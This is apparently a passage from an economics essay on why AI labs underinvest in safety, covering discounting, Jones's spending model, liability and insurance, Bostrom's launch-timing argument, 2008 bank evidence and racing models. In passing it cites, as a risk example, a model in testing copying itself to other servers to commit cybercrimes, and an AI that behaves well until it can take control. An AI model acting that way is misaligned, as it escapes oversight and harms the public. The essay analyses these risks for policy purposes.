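A rate of 3% may be too low for a company. Managers often require new projects to earn more than the company pays for its capital. The software company Intuit told investors in 2014 that its capital cost about 9% or 9.5% a year, but that it wanted projects to return at least 15%. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected such statements from many companies' conference calls. They found that changes in the cost of capital take many years to affect the rates managers use, so the gap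 between the two can be large and hold back investment.

At a discount rate of 20%, the weight falls to about 0.001 for harm in 20 years and 0.36 for harm in three. Moving the harm from 20 years away to three therefore raises the programme's value to the owners from about $10 million to $3.6 billion, or 340-fold. A nearer date has a larger proportional effect when the owners are more impatient, though the programme ends up worth less to them than to patient owners. Raising the rate from 3% to 20% cuts the programme's value by 97% when harm is 20 years away but by only 40% when it is three years away.

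In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner also find that impatience matters much less when the danger is close, though their setting is different. They calculate what share of its yearly consumption a society would give up to be safe from extinction if safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. To avoid certain extinction in 100 years, a society with a discount rate of 1% would give up almost everything, while one with a rate of 5% would give up only 27%. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, they would give up 98% and 81%. These shares are so large in large part because the calculation assumes 30% growth forever.

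Nobody knows the date of the harm, so a decision-maker should average the weights for all the possible dates. This gives a different answer from using the weight at the average date, because the early dates count for so much. For example, two people might both think the harm will come in three, 10 or 30 years but disagree about the probabilities. The person with the long timeline gives these dates probabilities of 10%, 35% and 55%, for an average of about 20 years. The person with the short timeline gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. The table shows what cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth in each case.

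| When the harm comes | Value to owners, 3% rate | Value to owners, 20% rate | Value to everyone, 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 20 years for certain | $0.3 billion | $0.01 billion | $549 billion |
| Long timeline | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $574 billion |
| Short timeline | $4.5 billion | $2.6 billion | $829 billion |
| In 3 years for certain | $6.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $914 billion |

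When the dates are uncertain, moving from the long timeline to the short one raises the value of safety to the owners less than fourfold at a 3% rate, instead of nineteenfold. Someone with a long timeline already had a reason to care, because a 10% chance of harm in three years accounts for almost half of their total weight. A lab that neglected safety under a long timeline was therefore neglecting a harm that might well have happened while its own managers were still in their jobs.

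Forecasts have been moving towards the earlier dates at the bottom of the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several independent forecasting methods and finds that the dates have moved earlier and that the range between optimists and pessimists has narrowed. It also stresses that experts still disagree for good reasons.

Real decision-makers may not average the dates in this way. If they did, they would prefer a prize with an uncertain payment date to the same prize on the average date. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) reports an experiment with real rewards in which almost all subjects made choices that broke this rule. People may think differently about losses than about prizes, but the result is a reason to treat the averages as a guide to what executives should do rather than a prediction of what they will do.

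### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The $100 trillion loss was an arbitrary figure. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts instead from the value people place on their own lives. He asks how much people alive today should spend to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone, if they care nothing for future generations.

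US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. If the danger were 20 years away, people could spend that amount gradually, at about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

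What people would pay to remove the whole risk is only an upper limit, since spending might remove very little of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption, *c*, and safety spending, *x*. They face a single moment of danger, after which they either die or live out their lives. They choose *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit they get from consumption before the danger, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, which falls as they spend more, *V* is the value of their lives afterwards, and β discounts *V* for the wait. The best share of income to spend, σ, satisfies

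σ / (1 − σ) = η × δ × *v*

Here η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income.

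In the main case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% in ten years' time, the discount rate is about 1% a year, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about a future generation as large as their own, optimal spending would be 29.5% of GDP.

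The best share of GDP to spend on safety falls to 8.3% if either the initial risk or the value of a life is halved, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones puts the right amount at 1% of US GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

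The date matters much less in Jones's model than in the trillion-dollar example. Moving the danger from 20 years away to five raises the best share of GDP to spend on safety by about two-thirds, from 10.2% to 16.9%. People in the model cannot sell their stake in their own lives, so the danger does not suddenly count for more once it falls within their horizon. When the danger is nearer, they also have fewer years in which to spend, so the remaining risk is higher (0.78% at five years, compared with 0.62% at 20) even though they spend more each year.

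### Whether the estimate holds up

The spending figures from the March 2025 version of Jones's model look too high on its own assumptions. US GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. That would lower each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count all ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of it as a cost. If it counted all ten years as a cost, the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero, because even the first dollars would cost well over $10 million per expected life saved.

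This problem does not affect the simpler calculation, in which removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person. But it means the case for very large spending depends on safety work being more effective than Jones assumes. In slides from August 2025, Jones described spending of $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, as easy to justify. Ten years of that spending would be worthwhile for about 340 million Americans if it lowered the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points. Jones's main assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.01 points.

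Nobody has good evidence about which figure is more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes limited evidence on how well leading developers' safety measures work in the long term. But Jones's assumption seems pessimistic for the first few billion dollars. It implies that $1 billion would lower the risk by about a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Yet some of the cheapest work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, might prevent a disaster.

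Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Their argument does not require governments to accept longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

### What this implies about impatience

If safety work is reasonably effective, people do not need to be unusually patient or altruistic to want more of it. Someone with a discount rate of 20% a year would pay about $1,800 today to remove a 1% risk of death in 20 years, but about $55,000 to remove the same risk in three years. Strong impatience could therefore explain why people tolerated low safety spending when they expected the danger in the 2040s. It does not explain well why people who expect the danger before 2030 would tolerate it, unless they doubt that the spending would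 work.

Jones's calculation also assumes that everyone decides together. An American who gave $100,000 to safety research alone would receive about one part in 340 million of the benefit to the country, and would be better off keeping the money however near the danger was. The owners of a lab have a stronger incentive because they can reduce the risk by much more, but they too would pay the full cost of work that mostly protects other people.

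Jones regards these externalities as huge and thinks the labs will almost certainly not reach an efficient outcome without intervention. One policy he raises is a tax on the specialised chips used to train AI, with the revenue going to safety research.

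## What decision-makers lose if catastrophe comes while they are in place

An executive can be in office when a catastrophe happens and still lose little compared with the damage. A company can lose no more than it owns, and its shareholders no more than their shares. A nearer date makes decision-makers give a loss more weight, but it does not increase the fraction of the damage they bear. The main exception is a catastrophe that kills everyone, including the people who run the labs.

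### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

When a limited company causes an accident, the victims can claim the company's assets but not its shareholders' houses or savings. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages a court orders. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability.

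Suppose an AI company could cause an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $5 billion of expected damage. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. A company with $100 billion in assets would save $5 billion on average, so it would take the precaution. A company with $30 billion would save only $1.5 billion, because it can't lose more than it has, so it would refuse. A company needs at least $40 billion in assets to recoup the cost of the precaution.

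Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires this precaution, a company that takes it owes nothing even if the accident happens. The company with $30 billion can now avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $3 billion, so it takes the precaution. The threshold for taking it falls to $20 billion. Shavell proves a general version of this result, but it depends on courts knowing how much care to require, which nobody has settled for frontier AI.

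When accidents are rarer and larger, a company must be much richer before liability gives it reason to take the precaution. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage and the precaution cut its chance from 1% to 0.5%, the precaution would still prevent $5 billion of expected damage. But the company would need $400 billion in assets to want the precaution under strict liability, or $200 billion under negligence, regardless of when the accident happened.

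Limited assets also affect which projects a company takes on. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the company has only $100 million to lose. Companies can also reduce what victims could claim by paying out cash to shareholders or by borrowing from secured lenders, who are paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy.

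The risk of bankruptcy also has a small effect in the opposite direction. If an accident would bankrupt a company, any money it had saved by skimping on safety would go to the victims, so safety effectively costs the company slightly less. The company would lose those savings only if the accident happened, so a 1% chance of an accident makes safety about 1% cheaper.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages. Trout, its author, estimates that this is about the most a single company can insure commercially. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could have paid that much. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not have, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed to raise new money. Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk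 would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

The leading labs have become much richer since then, and $20 billion is now a small fraction of Anthropic's market value. But Trout's conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, which reflects what insurers can cover rather than what a catastrophe could cost. A lab's market value also overstates what victims could collect, because much of it consists of software, reputation and expected profits, which might be worth little after a disaster. Staff could also leave, since Californian law does not let employers stop them from joining a competitor.

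### Accidents that companies already have reason to prevent

Trout classifies accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are. The table gives his examples for AI.

| Who suffers | Small and frequent | Rare, and costing over $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A chatbot gives a user harmful advice | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major technology platform |
| Outsiders | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work | A model in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

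Companies have the most reason to prevent small, frequent harms to their customers. A chatbot that invents facts annoys users every day and is hard to sell to a bank, so a company that fixed the problem would gain business. Safety is then part of the product's quality, so competition can encourage it even without lawsuits.

Companies have little commercial incentive to prevent rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers will not pay much more for a model that is less likely to attack somebody else's computers. Companies also have little experience to learn from, and if their precautions work, nothing visible happens. Trout thinks that AI companies neglect these risks in particular, and cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples included problems such as biased decisions.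 The survey is weak evidence about companies because it measured what researchers wanted, not what labs were spending.

The fear of going out of business might make companies more careful than the judgment-proof problem implies, because a bankrupt company's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can even lead a company to take too much care, if accidents are the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is low profits, the company cuts its spending on care to stay in business. Most AI start-ups are more likely to fail by running out of money than by causing a catastrophe.

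A government might also rescue a lab it considered essential to the economy or national security. Even without a bailout, taxpayers would probably pay for some of the emergency response. But a serious accident could turn the public against the industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did with American nuclear power in 1979. A lab that expects harsh new regulation after an accident has more reason to avoid one than a lab that expects a rescue.

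### Insurance for AI catastrophe

Insurance can make a company pay for a possible disaster in advance, but the companies that most need this incentive have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys full cover for a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would not otherwise have to pay. If they care only about their average wealth, they will buy no cover.

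Existing insurance policies do not cover most AI catastrophes. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim.

Governments can require companies to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, two remedies that Shavell (2005) compares. There is some evidence that such requirements work. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. The rule reduced small producers' output and substantially improved their environmental results. But insurance can also make a company careless, because the insurer now pays for accidents. Whether insurance improves safety depends on whether the insurer can check the company's precautions.

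Insurance premiums give a lab a limited incentive to reduce risk because they reflect only the losses its policy covers. If a lab had a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion accident, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $200 million a year. Halving the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion a year but save the lab only $100 million in premiums, or 2% of the benefit. The whole American property and casualty insurance industry has about $1.1 trillion of spare capital to cover losses of every kind.

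Besides adjusting the price, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it or require particular precautions as a condition of the policy. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer owned jointly by the labs. His model is the American nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, its operators created a body to inspect one another's plants, and they later linked its findings to the premiums their mutual insurer charged. The operators already had liability insurance before the accident, so ordinary cover had not been enough to prevent it.

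### Options and diversified investors

Some forms of pay reward executives for taking risks even when the risks are bad for shareholders. A share option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share price is below the fixed price, the holder doesn't buy.

Suppose an executive has an option to buy a share for $100. A safe strategy would make the share worth $110. A risky one would make it worth either $180 or $20, with equal probability. Shareholders should prefer the safe strategy, because the share would be worth only $100 on average under the risky one. But the executive makes $10 from the option under the safe strategy and an average of $40 under the risky one, because the executive loses nothing if the share falls to $20.

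The effect fades as the share price rises far above the option price. If all the share prices in the example were ten times higher, the executive would make $1,000 from the safe strategy and an average of $900 from the risky one. The option would then reward the choice that shareholders want. Early employees of successful labs, whose options cost them little, are in roughly this position. Someone who joined recently at a high valuation has more to gain from a gamble.

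Investors who own many companies can also tolerate a disaster at one of them. An investor with 5% of a $1 million portfolio in an AI lab loses only $50,000 if the lab collapses. A venture fund expects most of its investments to fail and relies on a few enormous successes, so it may prefer a lab that takes large risks.

But a diversified investor also owns some of the companies that a catastrophe would damage. If the lab's accident reduced the value of the investor's other holdings by 10%, the investor would lose a further $95,000. Such an investor has more reason to want safety than a founder whose whole fortune is in the lab, because the founder has nothing more to lose once the lab is worthless. However, any one diversified investor usually has few votes.

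### Why markets do not price extinction

Managers can learn about the risk of ordinary disasters from share prices. If investors think one airline is more likely to crash than its rivals, they can sell its shares and buy those of a safer airline, or bet that the first airline's price will fall. That airline then finds it harder to raise money. This works because investors will still be alive after a crash to collect their profit.

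Suppose two AI labs have the same expected profits if humanity survives, but one of them adds five percentage points to the risk of human extinction next year. Swapping the careless lab's shares for the careful lab's doesn't protect an investor, because both would be worthless to the investor after extinction, as would cash, gold and a bet against the careless lab. Since the shares are also equally valuable if humanity survives, they should have the same price, even if every investor knows about the difference in risk.

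Interest rates might rise with the risk of extinction, but that would make borrowing more expensive for careful and careless labs alike. Insurers would have no reason to charge careless labs more for cover against human extinction either, because they would never have to pay a claim.

Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but hopes that measures against smaller catastrophes would also reduce this risk. That seems plausible for some measures, such as better security and tests for dangerous abilities. It is less clear for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control, since it might cause no smaller accidents beforehand. He also suggests that governments could charge labs a premium for extinction risk and spend the money on safety, though he acknowledges that this would in effect be a tax rather than insurance. Somebody would still have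 to estimate the risk without a market price.

### Leaders would die too

An executive who loses nothing financially from human extinction would still die, and their children probably would too. This is a serious objection to the financial arguments above, and it suggests that a lab's leaders might want more safety than its finances justify.

Suppose a founder owns 2% of a lab, and a $2 billion safety programme would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The founder's share of the cost would be $40 million, and the other shareholders would pay the rest. Most people would not pay close to $40 million to improve their chance of survival by one percentage point, but a billionaire might. If the founder valued their own life at $10 billion, the programme would be worth $100 million to them, so fear of death could persuade them to fund a programme that protects everyone.

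The reply does not apply to catastrophes that most people survive. An engineered pandemic that killed 80 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history and could easily bankrupt the lab whose model had helped create it. But it would kill only about 1% of humanity, so a lab leader at average risk would have about a 99% chance of surviving, and a rich one could probably improve those odds by isolating. The risk to the leader's wealth and life would therefore not be proportionate to the harm.

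Self-interest may favour taking even a risk of extinction. Everyone alive will eventually die without a very large advance in medicine, which many people in AI hope advanced systems will provide.

### When a selfish person would accept a high risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the risk of being killed by AI with the deaths that AI might prevent, considering only the interests of people alive now. He uses "superintelligence" loosely to mean AI advanced enough to cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so he likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

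In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, about 0.07% a year, which gives them an average of 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building it gives people a longer life on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

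where *x* is the risk of extinction. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. This number depends heavily on the hope of defeating ageing. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

Bostrom gives a general formula that also allows for the quality of life. It is easy to add a discount rate. If someone has a yearly chance *m* of dying, discounts the future at a rate ρ and values each year at *q*, the rest of their life is worth *q* / (*m* + ρ). They should accept any risk below

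1 − (*q*₀ / *q*₁) × (*m*₁ + ρ) / (*m*₀ + ρ)

where 0 marks life without superintelligence and 1 marks life after a successful launch. The table shows the result for people with different amounts of life left, if success would give them an average of 1,400 years.

| Years left without superintelligence | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 3% rate, and life becomes twice as good |
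|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 96% | 34% | 14% | 67% |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 19% | 72% |
| 10 | 99% | 76% | 50% | 88% |

Older people should accept more risk because they have less to lose. Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg are in their early forties, so the row for 40 years fits them reasonably well. Demis Hassabis and Musk, who are in their fifties, should be somewhat more willing to accept risk.

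Discounting makes people more cautious here, the opposite of its effect in the horizon mismatch argument. An impatient executive cares little about a disaster in 20 years, but if the disaster might happen now and the reward is mostly centuries of extra life, impatience makes the gamble less attractive. A very impatient person might still accept it if success would immediately make life much better.

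In practice, labs can also wait and make the technology safer, so Bostrom calculates how long people should delay a launch. If the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains, the best delay for someone with 40 years left is only about eight months, without discounting. The first year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But the person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying of something else that year and missing an 80% chance of a very long life, which is a loss of about two points.

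In this model, someone with 60 years left should wait about four years, and someone with 10 years left should not wait at all. If the initial risk were 50%, the first should wait about 13 years and the second about four months.

The person with 40 years left would launch once the risk had fallen to about 19%, because waiting would then be more dangerous to them than launching. Fear of death therefore does not lead a selfish person to make AI nearly safe. If safety research were faster and removed half of the remaining risk each year, the same person would wait until the risk had fallen to about 3%.

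Bostrom's assumptions make delay harmful, but they also make safety work that causes no delay extremely valuable. If success brings 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 14 years to a person's life expectancy. A selfish leader who accepted these assumptions would have a reason to oppose a long pause, but should still want to spend heavily on any safety research that can run alongside the rest of the lab's work.

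An earlier model led to a similar worry. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the total risk. If a new technique lowered the risk of launching from 60% to 30%, a selfish leader who would have refused at 60% might go ahead, even though nobody would have launched without the technique.

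Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out most of what people could lose. It sets aside future generations, whose interests would favour a much safer and later launch. In a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people was correct. Commenters objected that people want the world to continue after they die. People also care about their families, but Bostrom thinks this has little effect overall, because concern for children favours waiting and concern for elderly parents favours hurrying.

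In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent. He was 58 when he wrote this reply and worried that AI might kill him before he reached 65. Bostrom's simplest model implies that someone his age should accept a risk of about 98%. One person's reaction cannot show how lab leaders think, but clearly not everyone who has thought carefully about the calculation accepts its conclusion.

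### The evidence from banks

The 2008 banking crisis is a test of how executives behave when disaster strikes during their tenure. Many chief executives who had led their banks into risky mortgage lending still held large stakes in them when the losses came.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive had shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. The banks whose leaders had the most to lose did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what would be expected if financial exposure made executives careful. An increase of one standard deviation in a chief executive's exposure, measured by how many dollars they would gain or lose when the share price moved, was associated with share returns that were 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008.

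Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that large cash bonuses or options had made the results worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis, and they lost around $30 million each on average. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the executives had done what they thought was good for shareholders and had not seen the crash coming.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argue in *The Wages of Failure* that such losses do not clear the executives' pay of blame. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at each of two investment banks that failed, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, took out about $1.4 billion and about $1 billion respectively through bonuses and share sales. This was more than their holdings had been worth at the start of the period, so they came out well ahead even though their remaining shares became almost worthless.

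Bhagat and Bolton (2014), in *Financial Crisis and Bank Executive Incentive Compensation*, studied the 14 largest American financial institutions over the same years. Their chief executives were about 30 times as likely to sell their bank's shares as to buy them on the open market. Bhagat and Bolton conclude that pay had encouraged excessive risk, and that the crisis was not simply bad luck.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compare many banks and look at who lost money in the crash. The other two studies add up what executives at the largest or worst-hit banks had received over nearly a decade. An executive can lose a fortune in a crash and still have gained from taking the risk. Suppose a risky strategy pays an executive $10 million in cash each year for eight years, after which their shares are worthless. A careful strategy pays $5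 million a year over the same period and leaves them with shares worth $20 million. The risky strategy earns them $80 million and the careful one $60 million, even if they never sell a share before the crash.

Neither side proves its case. Executives who receive much of their pay in shares will normally sell some and buy few, so frequent selling does not show that they expected a crash. Bear Stearns and Lehman were also extreme failures. Fahlenbrach and Stulz show only that executives with larger stakes did not run safer banks. Those stakes aligned them with shareholders, who can profit from risks whose losses would fall on a bank's lenders or on taxpayers. Aligning executives with shareholders would not have solved that problem and might have made it worse.

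### What carries over to AI

Evidence from banks counts against the idea that a lab will be careful simply because its leaders will still be there when things go wrong. Bank executives could take out large sums while the risk was building up, and people at AI labs can do the same through company-arranged share sales or, at Anthropic, on the stock market. If a catastrophe came in 2029, anyone who had sold shares in 2027 would keep the proceeds, provided they survived and money still had value.

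The explanation that executives did not foresee the disaster fits AI less well than banking. Bank chief executives before 2008 generally did not warn that their own products might destroy the economy, whereas several lab leaders have warned publicly that AI might cause a global catastrophe. But a leader can give that warning and still believe that their own lab is safer than the others, or that the danger will come only with the next generation of models. Lab leaders can therefore fail to foresee a disaster caused by their own products, as the bankers did, even though they talk about the risk much more.

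Most labs also lack some of the financial reasons that banks had for taking risks. In the sample that Fahlenbrach and Stulz used, shareholders' tangible equity averaged only 6.7% of tangible assets, so a fairly small fall in the assets' value could wipe out the owners and leave lenders with the rest of the loss. Because the government insured their deposits, ordinary depositors had little reason to watch what their bank was doing. Labs have relied much more on money from shareholders, who lose it if the company fails.

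The largest difference between the banking and AI cases is that no bank executive expected to die in a financial crisis. We can learn something from banks about how a lab would treat an accident that might bankrupt it, but very little about how its leaders would treat a risk to their own lives.

Bhagat and Bolton recommend that bank executives receive their incentive pay only in shares and options that they cannot sell or exercise until two to four years after they leave. Under the same rule, an AI lab executive who left in 2028 could not sell or exercise them until at least 2030. This would make it harder to profit from a risk by selling before the harm arrived. But the executive could still lose no more than the value of the shares, however much damage the lab did to other people.

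## How racing keeps safety spending low at any horizon

A lab could bar its executives from selling shares for ten years and still neglect safety, because a more reckless rival might overtake it in the meantime. Racing can therefore explain underinvestment even if nobody leaves before the harm occurs.

### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

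A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is

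1 − μ/(*en*)

as long as μ is smaller than *en*. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams, but only lowers it to 60% for five.

In this model, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety.

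The model has no discount rate, and nobody in it ever leaves. A disaster hurts the team that caused it as much as it hurts the others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore show that a race can produce very low safety even among people who are perfectly patient and will suffer the consequences. But because the model leaves out impatience, it can't be used to judge whether impatience or racing matters more.

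### Gan's race between three labs

Gan includes both. In this model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between research that makes its models more capable, safety research and serving customers. It chooses the share for capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. A lab that puts half of its computing power into capability research finishes the takeoff period in 18 months.

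Slowing down gives safety research more time, and a year of that research reduces the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. But a slower lab spends more months running the dangerous models it already has. Gan calls the difference between these two effects the value of a month, *V*. If *V* is 1%, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by 0.01.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a valuable business and one of them also wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership. Labs that finish earlier than their rivals are more likely to win it. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

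*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The symbols mean the following:

- *N* is the number of labs, which is three.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25%, or 3% a year.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. At the assumed value of 0.075 a month, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs could win or keep. It is 50%.

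An example in dollars shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the prize is worth $3 trillion and each lab is worth $1 trillion without it. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its stake is worth $2 trillion, which is the $1 trillion plus a third of the prize. Waiting a month costs it 0.25% of that stake, or $5 billion. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs another $50 billion. The total is $55 billion, or 2.75% of the stake.

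The month must therefore cut the hazard by 2.75% for the lab to break even. But one lab waiting alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together, so *V* has to be three times as large, or about 8.3%.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this hurdle, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The remaining 0.50 comes from the hazard externality, because a lab that slows down also protects its rivals' stakes but gains nothing from that protection. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would lose ground, and the labs would take all of the protection into account. They would then accept another month of delay if it cut the hazard by at least 0.25%, which is 1/33 of the hurdle without the rule.

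The table shows the model's results without one or both of these forces. The takeoff length in the second row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
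| Hazard externality without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which force we remove first. Ending the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If we first make each lab count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest then brings only 39% of the improvement. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. If a lab ignores two-thirds of the benefit of waiting, that benefit must be three times as large before the lab will give up any advantage, including a better chance at the prize.

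### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so it is a scenario rather than a measurement. Gan repeats the exercise with a risk of 25%. The racing hurdle then falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule would lower the risk to 3.8%. Ending the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality explains more of the danger than the contest does.

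If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the labs would move this fast even without a contest. At a risk of 10%, another month of delay is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% from discounting and the hazard externality alone. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median risk estimates at 5% to 10%, though not for a takeoff at full speed. A lab whose leaders think the risk is this low might hurry even with no prize to win.

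Gan also did not measure the strength of the contest. He assumes that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, then sets κ at whatever value makes that choice rational. Anything else that makes a lab hurry, such as overconfidence in its own safety or a need for revenue, would therefore be counted as part of the contest. The calculation shows that patient labs facing a 75% risk must have some strong reason to hurry, but that reason need not be commercial leadership.

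The model is also more about speed than spending. When Gan forces every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power from customers. The larger safety budget still lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%, but the labs use part of the gain to go faster. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the labs signed in September 2026, would not slow the race in the model because it sets no limit on speed.

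### What one careful lab can achieve

Suppose one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level that would be best for all three under a common rule. Its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction the labs would get if all three followed the rule. The careful lab also gives up most of its chance of winning the prize.

A milder common rule that could delay takeoff by at most a year would do better than this, lowering the risk to 47%. Publishing every discovery immediately would have the same effect as a full common rule, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would also read what they published.

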